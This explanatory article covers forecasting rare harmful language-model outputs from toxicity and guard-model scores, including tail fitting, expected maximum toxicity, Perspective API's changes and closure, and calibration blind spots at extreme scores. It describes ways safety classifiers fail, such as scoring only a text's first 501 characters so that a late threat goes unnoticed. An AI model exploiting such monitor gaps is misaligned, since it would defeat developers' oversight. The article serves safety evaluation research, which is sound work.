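# Harm classifier scores in forecasts of rare model behaviour, and why they fail at the extremes

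## What is a harm score, and why extrapolate its tail?

A harm classifier is a model that takes in a text and returns a harm score, which estimates how likely the text is to be toxic or otherwise harmful. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. Developers of large language models rely on harm scores because their models produce more text than any team of people could read. They use the scores to clean training data, block bad replies and compare models.

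Some evaluators also use harm scores to forecast. They score a few thousand outputs, fit a curve to the highest scores, and extend the curve to estimate how high the scores will go among the millions or billions of outputs the model will produce in public use. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river records. It appeals to people who test language models because an ordinary test can establish little about rare events.

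### What a clean test can establish

Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 outputs and finds nothing harmful. If a share p of all outputs is harmful and the outputs are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is about 5% at p = 0.003 and smaller at any higher p. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

The same reasoning works for any number of outputs n. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and works out what it means for safety benchmarks. For common harms, 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out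 a harm rate of 1%, and the public benchmark AdvBench has 520. For rare harms, a clean result is close to worthless. By Kaur's formula, a clean result on 520 prompts is nearly 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.003 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 200,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 100,000.

Failures too rare to show up in an evaluation can still happen often in deployment, because deployed models handle far more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. The expected number of failures is the volume times the failure rate, a formula that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to turn test results into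 incident counts. The clean test above is consistent with a harm rate of zero, but also with one just under 3 in 1,000, which would mean close to three million harmful outputs a day at a volume of a billion. The evaluator would need three billion clean outputs to bring the upper bound down to one harmful output a day.

Rare harm of this sort does exist. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% drew at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Everyday users seldom send requests like these, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary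 traffic. But a popular model gets thousands of attempts, and it may well comply on the five-thousandth after refusing on the first.

Harm scores look useful when a test finds no harmful outputs, because the scores still vary even though every output would get the same "not harmful" label. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example with 2,000 outputs from the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The mean toxicity score was 0.0027, while the worst tenth of the outputs averaged 0.021. Both numbers are far below any score at which people would usually call a text toxic, but the second is about eight times the first. How quickly scores become rarer as they rise may show how often they will reach the top of the scale.

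Kaur points out that relabelling or aggregating test results cannot add to the evidence they contain. A score can provide more evidence only because it draws on the text itself, which contains more information than a yes-or-no result. But the extra information is about harmless outputs, so using it to forecast harmful ones requires assuming that harmless outputs are informative about them.

### Three sources of scores

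Evaluators use the word "score" for numbers with quite different origins, and the origin decides what an extrapolation of them could mean.

Toxicity classifiers are the oldest kind. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Zhou's numbers come from Detoxify, a similar open classifier from the company Unitary.

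Much of the training material for such classifiers comes from Civil Comments, a platform for reader comments that closed in 2017 and released its archive of about 1.8 million comments. Around ten annotators rated each comment. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the label is the fraction of them who called the comment toxic, so a comment that six of ten people call toxic is labelled 0.6. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict that fraction, and its score is best understood as an estimate of how many people would call a comment toxic. In a GitHub exchange about whether Detoxify's scores are probabilities or degrees of toxicity, the answer was that they are probabilities, like Perspective's. Perspective's own documentation explains a score of 0.8 as eight people in ten finding the comment toxic.

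The last step inside such a classifier deserves a closer look, because tail fitting depends on it. The network first computes a number ℓ that can take any value, positive or negative. It then passes ℓ through the sigmoid function,

σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)),

which squeezes the whole number line into the interval between 0 and 1. The logit undoes the squeeze: for a score s, it is log(s/(1 − s)). A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, a score of 0.9 a logit of 2.2, and scores of 0.99 and 0.999 have logits of 4.6 and 6.9. On the original scale 0.99 and 0.999 are practically neighbours. On the logit scale they are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.9.

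Guard models are newer. A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually so that a chatbot's operator can block the unsafe ones. It writes its verdict as a word, and the score comes from the probabilities behind that word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, spell out the calculation. The model assigns a raw value z to every token it could write next. The evaluator keeps only the values for "safe" and "unsafe" and rescales them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

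s = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)).

If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 1% and "safe" 3%, with the other 96% spread over words that aren't verdicts, the score would be 0.25. The formula simplifies to the sigmoid of z_unsafe − z_safe, so the logit of a guard's score is the difference between those two raw values. The score reflects how probable the model makes "unsafe" relative to "safe", and isn't calculated from human readers' votes.

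Some guards compute a score without generating a word. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, which is built to stop harmful replies mid-stream. It compares a reply with a few stored reference points for safe and harmful content and takes the sigmoid of the difference. As a side effect, the logit always stays between −10 and 10, whatever the reply contains, which matters to anyone studying extremes.

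The remaining kind is the judge, a language model that grades whether a response is harmful, often on a rubric with a few levels. Angell and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge, which returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or more. A rubric can at least be written to grade how bad a response is, but five values provide very little information for fitting a curve. Among 10,000 answers, the highest hundred may all score exactly 1, and the scores would not separate the worst of them from the rest.

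### Certainty and severity

A score is calibrated when it agrees with frequencies. Of the texts that a calibrated classifier scores 0.8, about 80% are harmful, and the same holds at every other score:

P(harmful | score = p) = p, for all p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. If a classifier scores every harmful text 0.6 and every harmless text 0.4, a cut-off at 0.5 separates them perfectly, but the scores are badly calibrated because all the texts scored 0.6 are harmful, not 60% of them. Real guard models tend to be overconfident instead. Liu and colleagues found this when they tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks. Most predictions from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Even the best of the nine at grading responses had an average gap of 11.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed*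 (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but have less reliable confidence estimates.

Researchers disagree about whether Perspective is calibrated. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of sentence openings for language models to complete, treats the score as a probability of toxicity on the grounds that Jigsaw calibrated it with isotonic regression. This method adjusts scores to match observed frequencies without changing their order. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score does not match prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators, because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset that was half toxic.

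Both can be right about the procedure, because calibration always holds for a particular mix of texts. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a mix that is half toxic and half harmless, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the text is toxic. If only one text in a hundred is toxic, and toxic and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores as before, the odds at 0.9 drop to 9 to 99, so only one in twelve texts with that score is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues have the stronger case in practice, because hardly any real collection of text is half toxic, and the outputs of a modern language model certainly are not.

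Even if a classifier were perfectly calibrated on exactly the right mix of texts, its score would measure certainty, not severity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about Perspective in a footnote. A text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.5, but the classifier is more certain that it is toxic.

The Civil Comments annotators recorded severity, but the dataset's main toxicity label leaves it out. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that annotators could choose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The main label counts both "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" as 1 and everything else as 0, as *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) documents. *A benchmark for toxic comment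 classification on Civil Comments dataset* lists a separate label for severe toxicity among the dataset's seven categories. But a toxicity score comes from the main label, and a classifier cannot learn the difference between "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" from that label.

In an invented example, ten annotators rate two comments. The first reads, "What a stupid article, and what a stupid man for writing it." Nine annotators choose "Toxic", so the label is 0.9. The second reads, "Families like yours usually move away after something happens to one of the children." Five annotators recognise a threat and choose "Very Toxic". The other five think it is a remark about the neighbourhood and choose "Not Toxic", so the label is 0.5. A classifier that predicts both labels perfectly will rank the insult well above the threat.

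Jigsaw evidently thought severity deserved separate study, because it later ran a contest in which raters saw two comments side by side and marked the more harmful one. Das, Saha and Das (2022) describe their entry in *Which one is more toxic?*. The organisers supplied no training data, so they built severity scores from older labels. They chose the weights by hand, giving 12 points to a "severe toxic" label, 9 to identity hate and 4 to plain "toxic". Their best combination of models agreed with the raters on 80.7% of the test pairs, and the winning entry on 81.4%. Older labels evidently carry a good deal of information about severity, at least after some reweighting. Severity is also hard for people to judge. Das and colleagues reviewed the 100 pairs on which their best single model disagreed most strongly with the raters, and they sided with the model in 68 cases.

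Over the full range of scores, certainty and severity probably rise together, since polite remarks draw few objections and vicious ones draw many. This relationship has to break down among the highest scores, which are the ones a forecast uses. Once every annotator would object to a text, the score cannot rise further, even for much worse texts. Zhou found that a sports fan's swearing and a fictional murder threat had nearly the same Detoxify score, just below 1.

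### Fitting the tail

A tail fit uses only the scores above a fitting threshold u, which the evaluator chooses. Zhou, for instance, scored 30,000 outputs from each of four models and started with the threshold that the top 5% exceed, which leaves 1,500 outputs per model. For each of these, the evaluator records how far it lies above the threshold. This exceedance is y = S − u, where S is either the score or its logit.

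Throwing away 95% of the data sounds wasteful. The justification is a theorem from the 1970s. For a very broad class of distributions, whatever they look like in the middle, the exceedances approach one family of curves as u rises, the generalized Pareto distribution:

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

G(y) is the share of exceedances that are no larger than y. The theorem also applies outside text. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train agents to avoid rare disasters. With the theorem, the evaluator doesn't have to model the many ordinary outputs, whose scores may follow no simple pattern and could make the curve fit the few extreme scores badly. When Jones and colleagues forecast a related quantity, the probability that a given prompt yields the harmful behaviour, their tail fit underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with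 72% for a curve fitted to all the data.

Only two numbers need estimating. The scale σ (unrelated to the sigmoid, despite the shared letter) sets how widely the exceedances spread. The shape parameter ξ determines what happens far out:

- If ξ is below 0, the tail ends. No score can ever pass u + σ/|ξ|, however many outputs the model produces.
- If ξ is 0, the formula becomes G(y) = 1 − e^(−y/σ) and the tail is exponential. Each further step of about 2.3σ makes an exceedance ten times rarer.
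- If ξ is above 0, the tail is heavy. Each tenfold drop in probability takes a longer step than the one before, so very large values stay possible.

To get a forecast from the fit, let ζ be the share of all outputs that score above u. The probability that an output scores above some higher level x is then ζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Set this equal to 1/n and solve for x:

x_n = u + (σ/ξ) · ((nζ)^ξ − 1), or u + σ · log(nζ) when ξ = 0.

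On average, one in n outputs scores above x_n. The chance that a given batch of n outputs contains at least one such output is about 63%.

An invented example illustrates the formula. An evaluator scores 10,000 outputs and works with logits. The threshold u = −3 corresponds to a score of 0.047, and 500 outputs lie above it, so ζ = 0.05. The fitted scale is σ = 1. The evaluator sets the harm cut-off τ, above which an output counts as harmful, at a logit of 7, or a score of 0.9991. The table gives the forecast for three values of ξ.

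| ξ | Logit expected once in 10,000 | Once in a million | Once in a billion | Outputs above τ per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 14.7 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 16.5 | 45.9 | about 49,000 |

The rows differ modestly in the first column, which is as far as the test reaches, but in the last column they range from no harmful outputs to 49,000. Even in the best case, where the data really do follow the curve, 500 exceedances can barely distinguish the rows. Zhou quotes the standard error of an estimated ξ as (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. If the evaluator's estimate were 0, the standard error would be about 0.045 and the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.09 to 0.09, which covers nearly the whole table.

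### What every such forecast assumes

Every forecast of this kind makes three assumptions, and they become harder to check as one goes down the list.

1. *The top scores follow the curve.* The theorem describes a limit, and no one can be sure that a particular threshold is high enough for the limit to be a good description. The standard version also requires outputs that are independent and come from one distribution. Still, the evaluator has the top scores in hand and can compare them with the curve, or raise u and see whether the estimate of ξ holds still.

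2. *The curve continues beyond the data.* In the example, the forecast goes from 10,000 outputs to a billion, a factor of 100,000. The only observations that could confirm such a step are the ones the evaluator does not have. Jones and colleagues tested their own forecasts, of a different quantity, over factors of up to about a thousand. They also assumed that the prompts in the test and the prompts in deployment come from the same distribution, and the public is under no obligation to cooperate with that.

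3. *A high score means harm.* More scores do not help here, however many there are, because the question is about the texts behind them and someone has to read those. There is reason for doubt before anyone starts reading. Welbl and colleagues note that classifiers like Perspective learned from forum comments and work outside their training domain when they score the output of a language model. If this assumption fails while the other two hold, the evaluator ends up with an accurate forecast of how often the classifier will return a high number.

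## What do expected maximum toxicity and similar metrics show?

Researchers produce most published figures on extreme harm scores without fitting a tail. They sample a small, fixed number of outputs for each prompt, keep the highest score and average these maxima over the prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* introduced this metric, called expected maximum toxicity, in 2020, and papers still report it. It describes the worst output in a small batch and is a poor guide to the worst that a model will do in public use, though readers can easily confuse the two.

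### The two metrics and their first results

The team behind the benchmark wanted to know how easily language models slide into toxic text while continuing ordinary sentences. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half became the prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, and Perspective scored them all. From the scores the team calculated two numbers:

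- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more, a cut-off that later papers copied.

GPT-3, the newest of the five models, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after non-toxic ones. Its toxicity probabilities were 0.87 and 0.50, so half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective rated as toxic. The other four models had similar scores. Even a model set to write like Wikipedia had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.49 after non-toxic prompts.

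These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. None of the five models had been trained to stay polite, and the prompts were deliberately skewed towards toxic text. 22% of them counted as toxic, against 2.1% of the documents in the same web collection. Three of the researchers also judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for human-written documents.

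### How far into the tail 25 outputs reach

Let F(s) be the probability that a model's output to a given prompt scores s or less. If the model produces k independent outputs, all of them stay at or below s with probability F(s)^k, so the highest exceeds s with probability 1 − F(s)^k. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under its curve of exceedance probabilities, which gives

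E[max] = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(s)^k) ds.

The exponent k determines which part of the distribution matters. With k = 25, a batch has a 93% chance of including an output from the top 10% of scores, a 22% chance of including one from the top 1%, and a 0.0025% chance of including one from the top millionth. On average, 1/(k + 1) of all outputs score higher than the maximum of k outputs. For k = 25 that is 3.8%, so expected maximum toxicity is roughly the score that 4% of outputs exceed. Outputs much rarer than one in a hundred hardly affect it.

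Toxicity probability comes from the same curve at a single point. For one prompt it is 1 − F(0.5)^25, where F(0.5) here means the probability of staying below the cut-off. The average over prompts doesn't show how often the model is toxic. GPT-2's figure for non-toxic prompts was 0.48, which would mean that 2.6% of the outputs were toxic if every prompt carried the same risk. The metric would also be 0.48 if 48% of the prompts always drew toxic text and the rest never did, but then 48% of the outputs would be toxic.

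Expected maximum toxicity also rises with k, even when the model stays the same. *RealToxicityPrompts* showed this by generating 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt, drawing random batches of different sizes from them, and averaging the batches' highest toxicity scores for each size. GPT-2 scored 0.44 with batches of 25 and 0.65 with batches of 100. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 outputs, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. Because the batches came from a pool of 10,000 texts, these averages cannot exceed the highest score in that pool.

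The prompted experiment collected much rarer outputs than its metrics show. GPT-2 wrote about 2.5 million continuations, so the data contained the one-in-a-million scores for that mix of prompts. But they barely affect the metric, which takes the maximum of every 25 scores and averages 100,000 such maxima. The sampling procedure also excluded some rare outputs. At each step the models chose only among the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, so the least likely continuations could not occur, though a product that samples more freely could produce them.

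The value depends on k, so comparing models that had different numbers of tries is unfair. The original study gave PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 while it writes, 10 tries per prompt instead of 25 because each output took 14 seconds. PPLM had one of the best results there, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.32 after non-toxic prompts, against 0.51 for plain GPT-2. When Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran PPLM with 25 tries in *DExperts*, it scored 0.520, almost the same as the 0.527 of plain GPT-2.

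The difference in the number of tries cannot explain the whole reversal. PPLM's toxicity probability was 0.17 with 10 tries, which could rise to at most 1 − 0.83^2.5 = 0.37 with 25 tries, still below GPT-2's 0.48. The unequal tries could therefore account for up to 0.20 of the original gap of 0.31. The two studies also used different sampling settings and different sizes of GPT-2.

HELM, a large benchmark collection from Stanford University, reports the same metrics with only five outputs per prompt. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that HELM's numbers are therefore not comparable with those from papers that followed the original protocol. The maximum of five outputs falls, on average, at about the top 17% of the score distribution. HELM's default sampling settings can make the five outputs identical,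 in which case the maximum is the score of a single output.

The names of the metrics have also become unreliable. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which tests reasoning models on 1,200 toxic prompts from the benchmark, defines toxicity probability as the probability of generating a continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Read as a rate per continuation, this definition gives 0.04 for a model whose continuations are toxic 4% of the time, while the 2020 definition gives 0.64 for the same model.

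*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) describes expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach and toxicity probability as its average score. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts, it reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 and a toxicity probability of 98.75%. An average cannot be higher than the maximum, so at least one description must be wrong. Anyone reusing such a number should look up how the paper calculated it, and preferably check the code.

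### Three models that the metrics rank wrongly

An invented example shows how little the top 4% may reveal about the rest of the tail. Suppose the score that one in n outputs exceeds has the logit

a + b · ln n.

This is the exponential tail (ξ = 0) from the previous section, with b as the scale σ. The number a sets where the scores start, and b sets how fast they climb as outputs get rarer.

Models A and B both exceed a score of 0.5 once in 25 outputs. The logit of 0.5 is 0, so a + b · ln 25 = 0, and the logit of the score exceeded once in n outputs is b · ln(n/25). Model A has b = 1 and model B has b = 0.5. The logit of 0.9 is ln 9, so A exceeds 0.9 once in 25 × 9 = 225 outputs. For B, ln(n/25) has to be twice as large, so n = 25 × 81 = 2,025. Model C has the same b as B but a higher one-in-25 score, 0.6.

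| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability (k = 25) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Expected maximum toxicity (k = 25) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Exceeds 0.9 once in | 225 | 2,025 | 900 |
| Exceeds 0.99 once in | 2,475 | about 245,000 | about 109,000 |
| Score exceeded once in a million | 0.99998 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

A and B have the same toxicity probability, and their expected maximum toxicity differs by only 0.04. Yet A scores above 0.9 nine times as often as B and above 0.99 about a hundred times as often. The metrics are more misleading for A and C, because both rate A as less toxic even though it scores above 0.9 four times as often.

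Measuring the one-in-a-million score directly takes millions of outputs, and the results would look the same for all three models, because papers usually print scores to two decimals and all three values round to 1.00. On the logit scale, the score is 10.6 for A and 5.3 for B. A single maximum therefore misses the tail when the batch is small and gets too close to 1 to distinguish the models when the batch is large.

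*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) contains an example of the second problem. It reports the highest toxicity value among each of four chat models' responses, and these maxima lie between 94.4% and 96.8%. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tie at 96.8%, although 39.5% of the first model's responses were toxic and 37.1% of the second's. The table also gives the mean of each model's 50 highest values, which is less sensitive to a single extreme output. But 50 outputs are the top half of 100 and the top thousandth of 50,000, so this mean also depends on how many responses the researchers collected.

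### Tail averages

Averaging a fixed fraction of the outputs solves that problem. The financial industry has long done this to summarise bad losses, under the names tail value at risk (TVaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, write it as an average of quantiles. If q(p) is the score that a share p of outputs do not exceed, then

CVaR_β = (1/(1 − β)) · ∫_β^1 q(p) dp.

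With β = 0.96, the tail average is the average score of the top 4% of outputs. To estimate it from 10,000 outputs, an evaluator sorts them by score and averages the 400 highest scores. Zhou's figure for the worst tenth of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs was a tail average with β = 0.9.

Collecting more outputs makes a tail average more precise but does not systematically raise it, as it does a maximum. The average also reflects how far scores lie above the edge of the tail, so it can distinguish two models that have the same score at the edge of the top 4% but very different scores beyond it. A and B in the example are such a pair. Their tail averages are 0.69 and 0.61, a gap twice as large as the gap in their expected maximum toxicity.

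*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses tail averages to rank models. Scores are reversed so that low values are bad, and one model counts as better than another if its tail average is at least as good for every size of tail, from only the worst outputs to all of them. Since real models rarely meet this standard, the method measures how badly each comparison violates it and ranks the models by that.

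The toxicity test used five open models and about 20,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, half with scores above 0.8 and half below 0.2. Each model completed every prompt ten times, producing about 200,000 completions, which Perspective scored for toxicity and five related attributes. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most toxic. On the combined set of prompts, plain quantiles ranked the models in the same order as tail averages.

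A separate test of how well twelve models follow instructions provides a better argument for the method. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by tail averages but sixth by the usual measure, which counts how often a model beats the others and ignores how badly it loses.

A tail average still describes only the outputs already collected. One-in-a-million outputs make up one in 40,000 of the top 4%, so even if they all scored 1, they could contribute only 0.000025 to the average. Model C's average is 0.70 and model A's is 0.69, so A looks slightly safer on this metric too. An evaluator can choose a narrower tail, but 10,000 outputs are too few to have a top millionth.

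A tail average has the advantage of relying on only the last of the three assumptions behind a tail forecast, that a high score means harm. It also relies on a score meaning the same thing each time it is measured, which was not true of Perspective scores.

### The retraining and closure of Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time, gave users no access to earlier versions and did not announce every update. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but it means that benchmark scores from one year and the next come from different versions of the model.

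Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by using the service to rescore the texts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The change was larger at the top of the scale, where only 5,228 of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more still did.

Many of the old high scores were mistakes. One prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01. A question about developing an "IoT product" (an internet-connected device) dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version also classed 232 prompts as toxic that the old one had not, and the biggest increases were for texts with slurs or inventive swearing that the old version had missed. The newer version was evidently better, at least on these examples. This is a problem for tail metrics,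 because some of the texts with extreme scores in 2020 were harmless.

Metrics computed on model outputs also changed. UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, had a reported expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs and got 23.6%. They also rescored HELM's 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The expected maximum toxicity of 18 models changed, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 34th place to 23rd. The average change was 0.041, about as large as the gap between models A and B above.

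Rescoring changed different systems' scores by different amounts, so no single conversion factor can turn 2020 scores into 2023 scores. Relative to the other methods in its comparison, UDDIA looked more toxic after rescoring than before, and DAPT, which trains a model further on harmless text, looked less toxic. Rescoring only the outputs does not make results comparable either, because the prompts are still split into toxic and non-toxic by their old scores. Pozzobon and colleagues found that mixing old and new scores in this way makes models look less toxic than rescoring both prompts and outputs does.

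The problem affects many papers. Of the 241 papers in the survey by Hartmann and colleagues, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Some studies used it for both. For example, *RealToxicityPrompts* trained GPT-2 on the 2% of web documents with the lowest Perspective scores, in its version of DAPT, and then used Perspective to evaluate the result. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, a model trained this way may learn it from the "clean" documents and still score well.

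The survey also mentions that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. This matters more now than it did in 2020, because 20-token continuations fit within the limit but a full-page chatbot answer does not. The long answer's score reflects only its first few sentences, so a threat in the last paragraph has no effect on any maximum or tail average.

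Rescoring will end when Perspective closes at the end of the year. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone service. Published comparisons remain informative where one team scored all the models at about the same time, because the same version was used throughout. Comparisons across years were already doubtful, and from January nobody will be able to fix them by rescoring the old and new outputs together.

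Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to test how closely a replacement's scores match Perspective's on those texts, but not to get Perspective scores for what future models write.

*TriEval* (2026) was among the early papers to switch from Perspective to a judge model, because changes to Perspective made results hard to reproduce. A judge model solves this problem only if it stays fixed, so Hartmann and colleagues recommend using open models with clear version numbers and fully disclosing the instructions given to any judge.

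In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) replaced Perspective with an open classifier because the service might be discontinued. They describe the agreement between the two as high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each classifier flagged 10% of the texts, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that each did not flag about three in ten of the texts the other flagged.

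Even a kappa of 1 between two classifiers would not make their tail metrics comparable, because kappa depends only on which side of the cut-off each text falls. The classifiers could agree on every label and still give quite different scores to the worst outputs. A laboratory that wants to compare its 2026 models with its 2028 models should therefore keep the outputs and a copy of the classifier, and score both sets of outputs with the same version.

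## Why can a calibrated classifier be wrong at its highest scores?

A classifier can pass the usual check for calibration while most of its highest scores are wrong, because so few texts have such scores that they barely affect the result. In an exactly calibrated classifier, 97% of the outputs scored 0.97 would be harmful. Researchers can't check this at every possible score, so they check a summary, usually the expected calibration error (ECE), and call a classifier well calibrated when the summary is small.

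### How ECE weights the scores

To calculate ECE, an evaluator takes texts with known labels and sorts them into bins by score, for example from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Each bin has a gap between its mean score and the share of its texts that are harmful. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |h_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, N is the total, h_b is the share of harmful texts in the bin, and s_b is its mean score.

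*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, explains that the weights make the metric more stable and less sensitive to outliers. However, outliers are what a tail forecast is concerned with.

Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 outputs and puts 100 of them in the top bin, where the mean score is 0.97 but only 40 outputs are harmful. The gap between the mean score and the harmful fraction is 0.57, and the bin's weight is 0.001, so it adds 0.00057 to the expected calibration error (ECE). If the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every other bin, its total ECE is 0.057%, which is very low in a field where 10% counts as poor. But an evaluator who fits a tail to the top 0.1% of scores uses only these 100 outputs, and 60 of them are harmless.

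An ordinary calibration test would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 2,000 labelled outputs would contain only about two from the top bin. Some researchers report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and would be 0.57 here. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves it out because sparse bins and rare events can make it misleading. The objection is fair, since a gap calculated from two texts means very little. Changing the number of bins doesn't solve the problem. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), too few bins smooth real errors away, and too many inflate ECE with chance gaps.

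ECE can also be small because the scores are small. Zhou's 2,000 outputs from Qwen2.5-3B had a mean toxicity score of 0.0027. If none of them were toxic, ECE would be only 0.27%, but a tail fit would be based entirely on false alarms.

Most studies of guard models use a variant that further obscures errors at the top scores. They group texts by confidence, the probability that the guard gives to the label it chose. An output with a harm score of 0.03 counts as "safe" with 97% confidence, so it shares a bin with outputs that score 0.97. Suppose 90,000 outputs in the example have a mean score of 0.03, which predicts 2,700 harmful ones, and the true number is 2,643. The guard then labels 57 more of these outputs correctly than its confidence implies, and 57 fewer of the top 100, so the errors cancel and the bin appears perfectly calibrated.

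### What training leaves open

Training does little to prevent errors in the highest scores. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its average log loss, where the loss on each text is −log of the probability given to the correct label. This average, like ECE, gives rare texts little weight. Lowering the 100 top scores in the example from 0.97 to the correct 0.40 would reduce the average loss by only 0.0014. Training can correct such errors only if the training data include similar texts, and a model's rarest outputs are the least likely to be included.

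Log loss always falls as a classifier becomes more confident in a correct answer. For a harmful text with logit ℓ, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ℓ)), which is 0.030 at a logit of 3.5 and 0.0009 at a logit of 7. Once a network has separated the harmful training texts from the harmless ones, it can reduce the loss further just by enlarging all its logits, and the labels don't determine how large the logits should be. *Safety Reconstructed* points out that any rule that separates the two classes in the training data is good enough for this kind of training, even if the rule relies on shortcuts. Whether a text ends up with a logit of 7 or 10 may therefore depend as much on the length of training as on the text.

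In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) showed that a guard's calibration can get much worse with little change in its accuracy. They trained a small guard on several versions of each case, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. During training, they penalised the guard when its confidence in one version did not match the probability it gave to the correct label in the others. Removing the penalty raised calibration error (ECE) by 18.5, 28.1 and 19.4 percentage points on three benchmarks. The guard's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, changed by about 2 points at most.

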